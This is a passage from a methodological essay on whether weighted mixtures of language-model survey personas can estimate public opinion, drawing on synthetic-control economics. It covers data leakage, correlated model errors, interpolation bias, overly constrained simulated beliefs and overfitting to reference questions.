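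More detail improved the totals in the Dutch study but worsened them here, probably because the detail came from different sources. Jia and colleagues added things that a particular person had said. Li and colleagues used a model to generate the rest of a person's description from four facts. If the model produces sympathetic, liberal-minded people too often, longer descriptions give it more chances to do so.

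The census-based personas did poorly in Wang and colleagues' main test, but a model had filled in the details that the census leaves out, and Li and colleagues found that personas of this kind are skewed. The poor result is therefore evidence against inventing details more than against making personas resemble real people.

The personas in Wang and colleagues' study are also invented, but Wang and colleagues, unlike Li and colleagues, fit weights to them afterwards. Weights can correct a lopsided pool as long as it still contains dissenters.

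### Personas that have already read the survey

Placebo tests can be less reliable for personas than for states, because the model may have been trained on the answers. If pollsters published the answers to a test question before training ended, a good score is weak evidence about how the personas will do on a question nobody has asked yet. States don't have this problem, because the donor pool's data from 1988 could not contain information about California's later sales.

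Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, offer a way to look for this. They express a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people who would be equally accurate. If a true share $\theta_k$ of people choose option $k$, a random sample of $n$ people has an expected squared error of $V/n$, where $V=\sum_k \theta_k(1-\theta_k)$. A model with an average squared error of $G$ is therefore worth

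$$r = \frac{V}{G}$$

respondents, with $V$ also averaged over the questions. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a model worth 23 respondents would typically be off by about 10 points.

Bang and colleagues gave 16 models a description of the population and asked directly for the percentages. On 961 older questions from seven survey programmes, Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with estimates about as accurate as a survey of 23 respondents. On the 21 questions from the General Social Survey, its estimates were as accurate as a survey of 345, which would typically miss by under three percentage points on a question that splits 60–40. For the other six programmes, the equivalent number of respondents ranged from 13 to 79. Bang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised General Social Survey results, because the survey is so widely cited.

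They then collected 250 questions from polls that nine pollsters ran in October and early November 2026, after all 16 models had finished training. The models were worth 7 to 49 respondents on these questions, compared with 6 to 23 on the older surveys, and their ranking hardly changed. The scores were probably higher because the polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, which every model predicts better. Memory evidently doesn't explain the models' general accuracy, but it can still make a single familiar survey look much easier to predict than it is.

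A model may draw less on its memory of published results when it plays people one at a time than when it is asked for percentages. Huang and Lee's questions also came from the General Social Survey, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6's personas produced an estimate of 34% doubting vaccine safety, compared with 4% in the survey. Li and colleagues saw the same drift toward the Democrats in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, even though the models had almost certainly read the results. The models and questions differ across these studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

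The studies of personas vary in how well they guard against leakage. Jia and colleagues keep answers given after a 2023 cut-off out of the twins' descriptions, but the models are newer than the cut-off and may have been trained on those answers. Fröhling and colleagues consider leakage practically impossible for two of their surveys, from 2023 and 2024, and highly unlikely for the other two. The second judgement is harder to accept, because those interviews took place in 2017 and 2018, years before the models were trained. Wang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both used published Pew questions from OpinionQA. That collection is among the six where Bang and colleagues saw no jump like the one on the General Social Survey, which is somewhat reassuring.

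### Errors that every persona shares

Adding personas doesn't improve an estimate in the same way that interviewing more people makes a poll more precise, because a single model usually produces all the personas' answers. More personas can average out their separate errors, but not an error they all share.

Huang and Lee's vaccine question shows how large the shared error can be. About 26% of people neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe, and 4% disagreed. When GPT-5.4-mini answered as 340 personas built from real people's demographics, every persona agreed, so any weighting would give the wrong answer for about 30% of the population.

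Using several models would have helped on that question, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred in the opposite direction, but Bang and colleagues found that such cases are rare. They tried all 120 pairs of their 16 models with the best possible non-negative weights, and the median gain over the better model in each pair was 2.7%. Averaging two runs of the same model yields a similar gain of 1% to 3%.

The reason is that the models' errors are so alike. If $n$ models are each worth $r$ respondents and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, their average is worth

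$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}\,r$$

If each model is equivalent to $r = 20$ respondents and the models' errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$, two models together are equivalent to 22 respondents and a hundred to just under 25. Adding more models can never raise the total above 25. If the errors were unrelated, a hundred models would be equivalent to 2,000 respondents. In the real data, the 16 models combined were equivalent to 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. They would have been equivalent to 207 if their errors had been unrelated.

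Agreement between models is a poor check on a mixture. The two strongest models' estimates were much closer to each other than to the truth, and when the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time.

Bang and colleagues mostly asked for percentages and used no fitted personas, so their figures don't measure the shared error of a persona pool. But personas played by one model probably share more error than models from different companies do. A panel of 16 personas also failed to consistently beat a direct question, as one would expect if the personas mostly repeat their model's mistakes.

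The kind of model also matters. A base model has only learned to continue text, including text by people who disagree. Developers train most chatbots further to give the replies users prefer, which tends to concentrate their answers on one option. Fröhling and colleagues cite SimBench, a 2026 benchmark by Hu and colleagues, in which these assistant-tuned models did best where people largely agreed and base models did best where people were divided. This favours a base model for a pool that has to represent disagreement. Fröhling and colleagues did not test base models with their personas, so it is still unknown whether a good description can restore the variety that tuning removes.

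### Choosing a pool after seeing the results

Ferguson and Ross observe that economists have great freedom in choosing donors and no agreed criteria for doing so, even though the choice can change the answer dramatically. They point out that California is closer in population and output to Germany or Britain than to Utah. One researcher could plausibly argue for European donors on that ground, and another for American states because their attitudes to smoking are more like California's. A researcher who wanted a particular result could try both groups and report whichever one produced it.

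Persona pools leave far more room for this. There are only so many states, but anyone can generate another 300 personas for about a dollar. Wang and colleagues published enough detail to show what a selective researcher could gain. On their trust-in-science survey they tried pools of different sizes, and judged that the gains levelled off at about 170 personas. These are the squared errors on new questions from that size upwards, each an average of three runs:

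| Personas allowed | 170 | 210 | 250 | 290 | 330 | 370 | 410 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0100 | 0.0111 | 0.0124 | 0.0090 | 0.0133 | 0.0140 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |

The errors average 0.011 and show no clear trend across pool sizes, so most of the differences are probably chance. A researcher who reported only the pool of 410 would show an error more than a quarter below that average, and could easily invent a reason for choosing 410. Wang and colleagues used a pool of 300 in their main tests and reported results for all the sizes.

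Some plausible ways of improving a pool also do not help. Wang and colleagues sorted 1,000 census-based personas into 300 groups by the similarity of their descriptions and kept one from each. The selected personas had a squared error of 0.040, slightly worse than the 0.036 from 300 drawn at random, perhaps because different descriptions can still produce similar answers.

Researchers must also choose how to word the prompt and how to measure success. Huang and Lee tried six prompts containing the same facts. On the question about federal oversight of vaccine safety, putting a person's party first in a formal, survey-style prompt raised GPT-5.4-mini's agreement score by 0.18 and Gemini 3 Flash's by only 0.07. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, formal prompts on average improved agreement with individuals but worsened the fit to the population's totals. A researcher who picked the prompt and the measure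 after seeing the results could call the same change a success or a failure.

### What to fix in advance

Ferguson and Ross ask economists to state which donors they considered and exactly how they chose among them. For personas, a researcher could write the following down before fitting any weights:

1. The target population and the kind of target question. American personas may do for Hong Kong on questions where the two publics are alike and fail on the rest.
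2. The model and its version, when its training ended, whether it is a base or an assistant-tuned model, and whether each persona gives one answer or a probability for each option.
3. The source of every detail in a description, keeping what real people said apart from what a model made up, together with the exact prompt.
4. The number of personas and the rule for adding more. A rule that never uses human answers, like Wang and colleagues', can't steer the pool towards a good score.
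5. The grounds for dropping a persona. Wang and colleagues' default is to remove any persona that leaves a question unanswered or gives an invalid answer. That is tidy, but it could remove a whole point of view if the model tends to refuse to voice it.
6. The test, which should use questions that people answered after the model's training ended, one named measure of error, and two cheap rivals: a constant forecast and the model's own direct estimate of the percentages.
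7. How many times to rebuild the pool under the same rules. The spread of the scores then shows how much a good result owes to a lucky set of personas.

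## Whether averaging unlike personas misleads

A mixture can give a wrong average if its members are very unlike one another, an error economists call interpolation bias. *Why Synthetic Control estimators are biased and what to do about it* (Engelbrektson, 2021) gives a small example. Suppose a region's outcome is the square of one trait. The target region has a trait value of 2, so its outcome is 4. Two donor regions have trait values of 1 and 3, so their outcomes are 1 and 9. An equal blend of the donors matches the target's trait value of 2, but its outcome is 5 instead of 4.

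Other weights don't solve the problem. Putting 62.5% on the donor with the lower trait gives the right outcome but the wrong trait value, 1.75. An economist who fits both traits and past outcomes would see this misfit unless random variation happened to mask it. Engelbrektson adds random shocks that change the target's outcome to 5 and the donors' to 2 and 8. The equal blend then matches the target's trait and outcome exactly, but it predicts later years no better than before.

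### Extrapolation and interpolation

Kellogg, Mogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Matching and Synthetic Control to Tradeoff Biases From Extrapolation and Interpolation*, split the error of any weighted average into two parts. Write $g(x)$ for the average outcome of units with traits $x$, $x_1$ for the target's traits and $x_j$ for donor $j$'s. Then

$$g(x_1)-\sum_j w_j g(x_j)=\underbrace{g(x_1)-g\Big(\sum_j w_j x_j\Big)}_{\text{extrapolation bias}}+\underbrace{g\Big(\sum_j w_j x_j\Big)-\sum_j w_j g(x_j)}_{\text{interpolation bias}}$$

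Extrapolation bias arises when the blend's traits differ from the target's. Interpolation bias is the outcome of a single unit with the blend's traits minus the average outcome of the donors in the blend. In Engelbrektson's example, the extrapolation bias is 4 − 4 = 0 and the interpolation bias is 4 − 5 = −1.

Interpolation bias is zero for every blend only if $g$ is linear across the donors' range, meaning that a given change in a trait always changes the outcome by the same amount. Kellogg and colleagues call this a restrictive assumption about an unknown function. The simplest way to avoid this assumption is matching, which doesn't interpolate because it compares the target with only its nearest donor. However, matching can extrapolate badly when that donor is far away.

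Synthetic control chooses weights that bring the blend close to the target, regardless of how close each donor is. Kellogg and colleagues tested how much error this can cause by pretending that terrorism had begun in 1970 in each of 13 Spanish regions other than the Basque Country. Synthetic Andalusia matched the real region's output per head in the 1960s to within about $3, but was typically off by $501 a year afterwards. Synthetic Cantabria fit much worse in the 1960s, at $91, but was later off by only $116. Some of Andalusia's error may come from later events that nobody could have anticipated when choosing the weights. But matching with the best number of neighbours, chosen with hindsight, would have roughly halved the error, so the choice of donors mattered a great deal.

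### Keeping the donors close

One remedy is to penalise distant donors. Abadie and L’Hour (2021), in *A Penalized Synthetic Control Estimator for Disaggregated Data*, add a penalty to the usual fit, which Kellogg and colleagues write as

$$(1-\pi)\,\Big\lVert x_1-\sum_j w_j x_j\Big\rVert^2+\pi\sum_j w_j\,\lVert x_1-x_j\rVert^2$$

The left sum is the blend's distance from the target, and the right sum is the average distance of the blend's donors from the target. When $\pi$ is 0, this is ordinary synthetic control, and when $\pi$ is 1, all the weight goes to the nearest donor.

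Adding a third donor with a trait of 2.1 to Engelbrektson's example shows how the penalty helps:

| Weights | Trait of the blend | Predicted outcome (truth: 4) | Average squared distance of donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on 1, half on 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 1/11 on 1, 10/11 on 2.1 | 2 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| All on 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.41 | 0.01 |

Two of these blends match the target's trait exactly, so ordinary synthetic control cannot distinguish between them. Even a tiny penalty favours the one with closer donors, whose error is 0.1 instead of 1. When the outcome is the square of the trait and the match is exact, the error equals the donors' average squared distance from the target. Breaking ties among perfect fits is one of the main reasons Abadie and L'Hour introduced the penalty. A large pool of personas has many such ties.

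Kellogg and colleagues instead average the predictions of matching and synthetic control. To set the balance, they take the years before the event, repeatedly predict the next year from the earlier ones, and choose the mix with the smallest error. Across the 13 Spanish regions, the typical error averaged $261 for this combination, $289 for synthetic control and $496 for matching. The penalised method averaged $300 or $526, depending on how they scaled the regions' characteristics. The combination's advantage over synthetic control is modest for a sample of 13 regions. The best balance, chosen with hindsight, would have cut its error to $173, so past data were evidently an imperfect guide to how much interpolation was safe.

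### When the target is a population

California has one value for each trait, such as its average income, but each member of a population has their own. The population's answer is therefore an average of its members' answers, and a mixture of lifelike personas weighted by their true shares reproduces it however nonlinear $g$ is. Averaging a socialist with a libertarian does no harm when the weights match their shares of the population.

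Averaging unlike personas can mislead when the weights match only the population's average trait or its answers to a few questions. Suppose everyone in a town is a political moderate, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who gives equal weight to two personas, one at each end of the scale, would match the town's average, though neither persona is a moderate.

| Share saying yes | Town | Persona at 0 | Persona at 1 | Mixture |
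|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut taxes? | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Build more prisons? | 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Raise the minimum wage? | 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Would you accept a compromise? | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The mixture matches the town on taxes, prisons and wages because support for each rises or falls in a straight line along the scale, and it would match on any other question of this kind. But only moderates accept a compromise, so the mixture is off by 100 points on that question. More realistic personas would not help, since these two could already be answering exactly as real people at the extremes would.

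If the researcher adds a moderate persona, different sets of weights can fit perfectly but give different predictions, as they did with personas A, B and C. The prediction can be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on the moderate's weight.

The researcher needs a reference question on which moderates differ from people at both extremes. Suppose 80% of moderates but only 10% of people at either extreme agree that both sides have good ideas. Then 80% of the town agrees, and only a mixture of all moderates can match that. A pool with no moderates would miss by 70 points, so the researcher would see the problem. So the variety of the reference questions can matter more than their number.

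Penalising distant personas is a less reliable remedy here than in economics, because it isn't clear what the personas should be close to. Suppose another town is split evenly between the two extremes. Its average trait is also 0.5, so a penalty on distance from the average would move weight to the moderate persona. The mixture would then predict that everyone accepts a compromise, when nobody does.

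Abadie and L'Hour's method avoids this when data on individual units are available, because it builds a separate synthetic control for each one. With personas, a researcher would match each survey respondent, or each narrow group of respondents, with nearby personas and then average the results over the whole sample. This would keep both extremes in the divided town. But it requires individual answers or results broken down by group, so a researcher with only the published totals can't do it.

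### One persona for everyone

Instead of weighting personas, a researcher could ask a language model to answer as an average member of the population. This would work in the town of moderates. But in the divided town, the average persona would be a moderate who accepts a compromise, while a mixture of the two extremes would correctly predict that nobody accepts it.

The difference between the average persona's answer and the mixture's is the interpolation term in the equation from Kellogg and colleagues. This term is the mixture's error when the target is a single unit, as California was, but it is the average persona's error when the target is a population and the weights reflect who is in it.

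Wang and colleagues prove that one individual can represent any mixture of others if and only if the set of answer patterns that individuals can give is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The set isn't convex when each person ticks one box per question, because a 60 to 40 split is an average of people's answers that no single person can give.

Wang and colleagues think the condition is more plausible for language models, since prompts and further training can shift the probability of each answer. But the proof shows only that a suitable agent exists, not that asking for an "average American" will produce it. On the trust-in-science survey, Gemini 2.0 Flash did much worse when answering as an average American adult than an unweighted set of varied personas did.

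Averaging several personas' numerical answers into one synthetic respondent causes another problem. Curth, Poon and colleagues (2023), in *Cautionary Tales on Synthetic Controls in Survival Analyses*, studied synthetic patients built by averaging real ones. If each patient's outcome includes an independent random component with variance $\sigma^2$, the blend's variance is only

$$\sigma^2\sum_j w_j^2$$

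A blend of four equally weighted patients has a quarter of the variance of a real patient. It can therefore have the right average survival time and still misstate the share of patients who live past five years. A persona mixture avoids this if the researcher adds up the weights of the personas that give each answer, or draws whole personas in proportion to their weights, instead of averaging the answers.

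### Which answers go together

A single agent with the right probability on every question may still get wrong how often answers occur together. Suppose half the population says yes to each of two questions. An agent that says yes to each half the time, drawing its answers independently, says yes to both 25% of the time. In the population, the figure could be anywhere from 0%, if everyone who says yes to one question says no to the other, to 50%, if the same people say yes to both.

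In general, if shares $a$ and $b$ say yes to two questions, the share saying yes to both lies between

$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(a,\;b)$$

In the invented towns where 20% smoked and 60% supported a cigarette tax, the share who did both could be anything from 0 to 20%. There is less room for error when most people give the same answer. If 90% say yes to each of two questions, for example, at least 80% say yes to both. There is more room for error with more questions, because ten yes-or-no questions produce only ten totals, while describing how common each combination of answers is takes 1,023 separate numbers.

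This is the compromise problem with two traits instead of one. It is why the towns' totals could not show how many people would sign a petition to repeal the tax, since only smokers who opposed the tax would sign.

A researcher who knows what share of people both smoke and oppose the tax can treat that share as another reference question. The mixture's prediction for it is the total weight on personas who do both, so the usual fitting method works unchanged as long as the pool contains such personas.

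Simulated opinions tend to be tied together too tightly. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas from 28 language models with people in the 2024 General Social Survey, using 52 questions about attitudes. They estimated the correlation between every pair of questions, and measured in two ways how much the answers constrain one another:

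- **The share of variation along the strongest pattern.** If all 52 answers were unrelated and varied equally, any one pattern would account for about 2% of the variation. If one left–right scale determined every answer, it would account for all of it.
- **Effective dependence.** This is based on the determinant of the table of correlations, which is 1 if no answers are related and 0 if at least one answer follows exactly from the others. It can detect several separate clusters of related opinions that a single pattern would miss.

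Across the models, personas' answers were substantially more constrained than people's. Accounting for the demographic traits in the prompts reduced the constraint far more for personas than for people, so those traits evidently linked the simulated opinions much more strongly. The personas also overemphasised the main pattern in human opinion and lacked some of the secondary ones. Fan and colleagues' twins had a similar weakness.

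*Answering the persona, not the person* finds the same tendency in Europe. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini played 14,000 personas, each based on one respondent to the European Social Survey. The persona descriptions explained variation equal to 62% of the human variance for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini, compared with 19% for the people themselves. Across 15 questions, answers varied in the equivalent of about five independent ways among personas and nearly ten among people. Asking the personas again restored little of the missing variety.

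Basing personas on real behaviour doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *The Persona Fidelity Gap*, personas built from real users' histories ranked products fairly accurately, with scores of 0.72 to 0.85. But they covered less than 10% of the range of real users' preferences. Preferences of personas within a group had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.99 (1 means identical), compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real users.

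### Loosening the ties

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* tests whether weighting personas can reduce the overly strong correlations between their answers on unrelated issues. On a survey covering topics from climate policy to veterans' care, the researchers first adjusted the answers to match human totals within each party. The correlations were still 1.21 times as strong as in the human data for Qwen3.8-27B and 2.03 times as strong for Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Also reweighting the personas to match human totals barely changed these figures, to 1.23 and 2.04.

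A larger model, GPT-6.1-Sol, did not solve the problem. Before any adjustment, its correlations on the same survey were 4.65 times the human level, the most extreme of the three models. Drawing each answer at random from the party's totals, without a language model, gave correlations about half as strong as people's. Real opinions are evidently more correlated than party membership alone would make them, but much less so than these personas' opinions.

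Adding randomness to the answers weakens the correlations, but it also makes each persona inconsistent. People who answered the same questions ten days apart switched sides 8.1% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B personas adjusted by methods such as raising the randomness or adding backstories switched 15% to 18% of the time.

A better approach is to give personas lasting differences. The researchers assigned each one a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values, and positions on which it disagreed with its party. The less interested a persona was in politics, the more often it disagreed. They also made each persona's answers more consistent. With Qwen3.8-27B, correlations between unrelated issues fell to 1.10 times the human level, close to the 1.06 expected from comparing two samples of people. Its personas switched sides 7.4% of the time. With Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the correlations fell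 only to 1.30 times the human level. Results for GPT-6.1-Sol were mixed, partly because the model applied each disagreement to every question on a topic.

### Uses that need only totals

Many people who use persona mixtures have no interest in correlations. A company that wants to know which of five slogans is most popular needs five totals, and it doesn't matter whether the people who like one also like another. For such uses, a mixture that gets every combination wrong can still be good enough. Other uses need more:

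| Use | What the mixture must get right |
|---|---|
| Estimate support for one policy | The total for that policy |
| Rank several policies by popularity | The total for each policy |
| Estimate how many people support a whole package | How often people hold the views together |
| Estimate a policy's support among smokers | How smoking and support go together |
| Study which attitudes predict another | The correlations between answers |
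| Test whether a message changes minds | How each kind of person reacts |
| Simulate the same people over several months | How consistent each person is over time |

*Answering the persona, not the person* recommends synthetic respondents for exploring the likely direction of a result, testing questionnaires and comparing broad groups, but not for studying differences within a group. But in *Latent-Predisposition Personas*, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide among unadjusted personas as among people. A mixture may therefore correctly show which party is more supportive but exaggerate the difference.

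Using personas to test messages is especially risky. The same study gave simulated respondents news stories that framed government spending in different ways. Among real people, the stories shifted opinion on the relevant topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Personas built from demographics shifted by 0.64 with Qwen3.8-27B and 0.45 with Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The personas with lasting differences still shifted by at least 0.31. On Qwen3.8-27B, the demographic personas reproduced which effects were larger, with a correlation of 0.85. They could therefore help choose which messages to test on people, but not estimate how well a message would work.

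Someone who wants only the total for a new question sometimes still needs to know which old answers go together, because the total may depend on those combinations, as it did for the petition.

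## Whether a close fit on known questions predicts answers to new ones

When a researcher fits weights to known answers, the match comes partly from real resemblance to the population and partly from luck. Only the resemblance carries over to a new question, and the score on the reference questions doesn't show how much of the match is due to resemblance.

### Fitting noise

Pickett and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose a state's outcome averages 1 and every donor's averages 0, but each varies randomly from year to year, typically by about 1. An economist has data for only one year before the event. With enough donors, some will have had an unusually high year, and a blend of these can match the state exactly. In later years, the blend falls back to an average of 0, and the economist reports an effect of 1 that doesn't exist.

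A persona mixture can go wrong in the same way. A persona might choose "strongly agree" on one question only because of an oddity in the wording. If that answer happens to improve the fit, the persona receives weight, and that weight also applies to its answers to every other question.

Luck of this kind is harder to sustain over a longer period. Abadie and colleagues start from a blend that matches the target exactly in every year before the event, and prove a limit on the bias that luck can still cause. In its simplest form, the limit is proportional to

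$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{J}{T_0}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of a typical random shock, $J$ is the number of donors and $T_0$ is the number of years before the event. An average of $T_0$ independent shocks has a typical size of $\sigma/\sqrt{T_0}$, so more years help. More donors hurt because the fit can favour whichever ones happened to have the right shocks. Four times as many years halve the limit, and four times as many donors double it, although the number of donors matters less when very large shocks are rare. The limit also depends on how clearly the earlier years bring out each hidden trait.

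California had 38 donors and 19 years to fit, or two donors per year. In their main tests, Wang and colleagues fitted 300 personas to between 57 and 118 questions, or roughly three to five personas per question. The size of the shocks also matters. Thousands of people answered most of the survey questions, so the human totals contain little noise. But each persona gives only one answer per question, so any quirk in that answer directly affects the fit.

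*On the Properties of the Synthetic Control Estimator with Many Periods* (2019) examines what happens to the estimates when the numbers of donors and years grow together. According to the paper, the estimates may stay unreliable if the weights can be negative and there are nearly as many donors as years, unless the fit includes a penalty or a similar restraint. Wang and colleagues allow negative weights and have more personas than questions, so their method depends heavily on its penalty.

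### When the fit is imperfect

The limit assumes an exact match, which real data rarely allow. With an imperfect match, more data may not remove the bias. Suppose a hidden trait pushes outcomes up in some years and down in others. Donor A has one unit of the trait, donor B has none and the target has 0.8, so the right weight on A is 0.8. If $s^2$ is the variance of each donor's noise relative to that of the trait's influence, then over a very long period the fit chooses the weight $w$ on A that minimises

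$$(0.8-w)^2+s^2\big(w^2+(1-w)^2\big)$$

The left part is the error in the trait, and the right part is the donors' noise, which cancels most when the weights are equal. When $s^2$ is 0.25, the solution is $w=0.7$, and even a thousand more years of data would only bring the fitted weight closer to 0.7.

*Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit* proves that this kind of bias generally persists when the event is related to the hidden traits. For example, a state might pass a tobacco law because its residents are turning against smoking, which would have affected sales even without the law. A persona mixture faces an equivalent risk when the target question depends unusually strongly on a trait that the weights have slightly wrong, and adding reference questions would not fix those weights.

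The bias is small when the noise is small. In the example, reducing $s^2$ to 0.01 brings the weight on A to 0.79. *Revisiting the Synthetic Control Estimator* (Ferman and Pinto, 2017), an earlier draft of the same work, points out that a good fit is also more likely when the noise is small. A close fit is therefore some reassurance that the bias is small, unless it came from having a great many donors.

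Economists have proposed several remedies. One is to subtract each unit's average before fitting, so that the weights don't have to account for permanent differences in level. The artificial respondents that Fan and colleagues add to their mixtures serve a similar purpose. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) describes another remedy, which weights the earlier years as well as the donors, favouring years that best predict the donors' later outcomes. A persona version would give more weight to the reference questions that best predict the personas' answers to the target question.

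### Choosing a method by its fit

Researchers often try several methods and keep the one that fits best. Pickett and colleagues tested this habit on simulated data, where they knew the true effect. They based the simulation on Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its mineral wealth since 1982. The outcome was the share of people working part-time. They used ten years of real data on American states to simulate a hundred years, with the dividend starting halfway through, and added an effect of 1.7 percentage points to Alaska. They repeated this 1,000 times in each of eight settings, which differed in how much the other states resembled Alaska and in how outcomes changed over time.

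Small choices in setting up synthetic control can change its estimates a lot, although many users assume they don't matter. For example, data on race, education and industry come as shares that add up to 100%, so economists often leave out one category of each. In one study, there were 60 ways to do this. When the states were alike, the standard deviation of the estimates across the 60 ways was just over 5% of the outcome's own standard deviation. In the worst setting, it was 35% with the default option in the R version of the standard software and 55% with the Stata default.

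The shares of people choosing each answer to a survey question add up to 100%, so leaving out one option per question could change a mixture's weights. Wang and colleagues avoid this by fitting every option, but a ten-option question then counts five times as much as a yes-or-no question. When they made every question count equally on the trust-in-science survey, the squared error on new questions stayed at 0.0087.

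Users also tend to leave out background characteristics when past outcomes already match well. In the Alaska simulations, including them improved the fit of standard synthetic control 64% of the time, and in those cases it also greatly reduced the bias. In the other 36%, leaving them out gave a better fit but only slightly less bias.

Pickett and colleagues found that a closer fit did not reliably mean a smaller error, although this is the assumption that matters most for persona mixtures. Across all methods and settings, the rank correlation between misfit and bias was often near zero and sometimes negative. In one setting, it was 0.449 for standard synthetic control but only 0.04 for generalised synthetic control, a related method based on a factor model. For standard synthetic control, the correlation weakened when they shortened the period before the dividend from 50 years to 20 or 5.

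Pickett and colleagues also ranked nine versions of the methods by fit and by bias in each simulation. The version with the best fit ranked lowest in bias more often than it took any other rank, but its third most common rank was the highest bias of the nine. The version with the second-best fit had the lowest bias more often than the best-fitting one, and the highest bias much less often. One method produced a cluster of almost perfect fits with worse than average bias. They attribute such cases to overfitting.

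These simulations favored synthetic control, because every state followed the same rules for how its characteristics affected part-time work. Nothing guarantees this for a persona pool, so a close fit is likely to be even less predictive there.

Some economists drop early years that their blend can't match. Pickett and colleagues suggest treating this as a failed placebo test, since the blend failed to predict those years. The same applies when a researcher removes reference questions that the personas answer badly.

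It is better to hold back some of the earlier data. Abadie describes splitting the years before the event into two parts, fitting the blend on the first and using the second to decide how much each characteristic should count. Abadie also suggests pretending the event happened earlier than it did and checking whether the blend still follows the target up to the real date. Pickett and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how well this check predicts a method's accuracy.

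### Coincidences that last

Holding back data is less useful when the same coincidence runs through all of it. Two unrelated economies can drift in the same direction for decades if each moves up or down by a random amount every year, with no tendency to return to its earlier level. *The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method* (Liu and Xu, 2026) explains that a blend of such donor economies can follow the target closely by chance, then diverge from it after the event. A longer history doesn't solve this, because drift accumulates over the years while ordinary noise averages out.

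Economists can remove the drift by matching year-to-year changes instead of levels. But this discards much of the information in trends that the target and donors really share, which are among the best evidence for choosing donors. Liu and Xu's method is a compromise. It fits the donor weights together with a smooth curve for the target alone, then extends that curve into the future. To decide how much the curve should explain, they fit the model up to some date, predict the next few years, move the date forward and repeat. When they applied the method to Hong Kong's output per head around its 1997 return to China, this test led them to a setting between the two extremes. The method also predicted held-out years better than the alternatives they tried.

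Survey questions have no natural order, so personas can't drift in this way. But surveys usually include several questions on each topic, and one error can affect the answers to all of them. Suppose a language model makes its rural personas too favorable toward guns. A few of these personas might receive weight because their error happens to cancel another error in the pool. The two errors would also cancel on twelve more questions about guns, so adding those questions wouldn't reveal the coincidence.

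The formula for combining models with correlated errors also applies to questions. Ten questions on one topic, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, provide less information than two independent questions. A hundred questions in ten such blocks therefore provide about as much information as 18 independent questions.

### A hundred questions and 300 personas

With 300 personas and about a hundred questions, many different sets of weights fit almost equally well, as they did for personas A, B and C. Wang and colleagues treat each answer option as an observation, which overstates the amount of data because the last option's share for each question follows from the others.

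Their results show some overfitting. On the trust-in-science survey, a variant of their regression had a squared error of 0.0040 on the questions it was fitted to and 0.0082 on new ones, so the typical miss rose from about 6 points to 9.

Researchers who choose a penalty's strength by holding out some of the data should hold out whole questions rather than single answer options. If the "yes" share of a yes/no question is in the fitting data and the "no" share is held out, predicting the "no" share is not a real test, because it is just 100% minus the "yes" share.

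A random split of whole questions can still make the test too easy. Suppose a survey has 100 questions, with 85 used for fitting and 15 for testing. If a test question has one near copy elsewhere in the survey, the copy has an 86% chance of being among the fitted questions. If the test question belongs to a set of five similar ones, at least one of the other four will almost certainly be among them.

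Word overlap can identify near copies of questions with little computation. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) remove common words and word endings from two questions, then divide the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both. For example, "Do you trust scientists to act in the public interest?" and the same question about journalists share four of six remaining words, for a score of 0.67. To compare entire questionnaires, they use the highest score for any pair of questions, because an average could hide a single near copy.

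A word-overlap check misses questions that mean the same thing in different words. "Should the government raise cigarette taxes?" and "Is tobacco duty too low?" share no words, so somebody still has to read the questions or group them by topic.

How to split the questions depends on what the mixture is for:

| Keep together when splitting | What the score then measures | What could still make it too good |
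|---|---|---|
| All options of a question | Prediction of another question in the survey | Near copies in the fit |
| Sets of similar questions | Prediction of a new question on a familiar topic | Other questions on that topic |
| Whole topics | Prediction on an unfamiliar topic | The same respondents and style of question |
| Whole surveys | Prediction for a different survey | Polls from the same period |
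| Everything after a certain date | Prediction of later opinion | A model trained on the later results |

Researchers should tune the penalty on the same kind of split they use for the final test. A penalty that works best when near copies of the test questions are available may be too weak for a new topic. They also need to set aside some questions that they don't use to make any modeling choice. When there are only a few topics, it makes sense to hold out each one in turn and report all the scores, since a single topic could be unusually easy or hard.

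### New topics

Wang and colleagues, who otherwise split questions at random, also tried a topic split on the World Values Survey. They fitted the weights to questions about general attitudes, religion and ethics, then predicted about 60 questions on political interest and political culture. Gemini 2.0 Flash played the personas, as it did in their random-split test on the same survey:

| | Squared error, random split | Squared error, new topic | Typical miss, random split | Typical miss, new topic |
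|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.0149 | 0.0217 | 12 points | 15 points |
| Great Britain | 0.0141 | 0.0249 | 12 points | 16 points |
| Hong Kong | 0.0242 | 0.0284 | 16 points | 17 points |

The squared error was 46% higher on the new topic for the United States, 77% higher for Great Britain and 17% higher for Hong Kong. The two tests used different target questions, so part of the increase could come from the political questions being harder to predict. The increase is still consistent with related questions making a random split easier.

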